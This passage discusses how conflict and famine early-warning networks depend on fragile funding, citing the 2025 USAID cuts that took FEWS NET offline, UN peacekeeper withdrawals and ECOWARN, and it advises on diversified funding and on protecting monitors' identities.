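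Companies and databases also depend on unpaid work. Trusted Partners donate their time to Meta, and according to CSET, incident databases rely on volunteers and irregular donations. A company that uses a network's warnings could reasonably pay for them, but the payment should not depend on the number of reports or on the network keeping quiet about the company's failures.

In January 2025 the United States suspended most of its foreign aid, and by March it said it had cancelled 83% of the programmes of its aid agency, USAID. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which USAID had funded since the 1980s, went offline within days of the suspension and resumed only part of its work later that year. The network forecasts hunger rather than violence, but its shutdown shows how fast even a large, long-established warning system can disappear when it depends on one donor. The effect on village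 conflict networks is harder to trace because small projects seldom announce that they have stopped paying for phone credit.

Funding cuts can also remove the people who respond to reports. In October 2025 the UN said it would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers from nine missions for lack of money. A monitor near a closed base may still be able to call in a report but find that nobody answers.

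ECOWARN, which belongs to a regional organisation, was still gathering its monitors in 2026. Public ownership may have helped it survive, and Smith recommends that national governments take over local systems that work. That could be dangerous where the government detains people for what is on their phones. In such places, having several smaller funders and enough in reserve to pay salaries for a few months would be safer than state support. At the start, the organiser should also agree with monitors on what will happen if the money runs out, including who will tell them, whom they can still call and who will destroy the list of their names.
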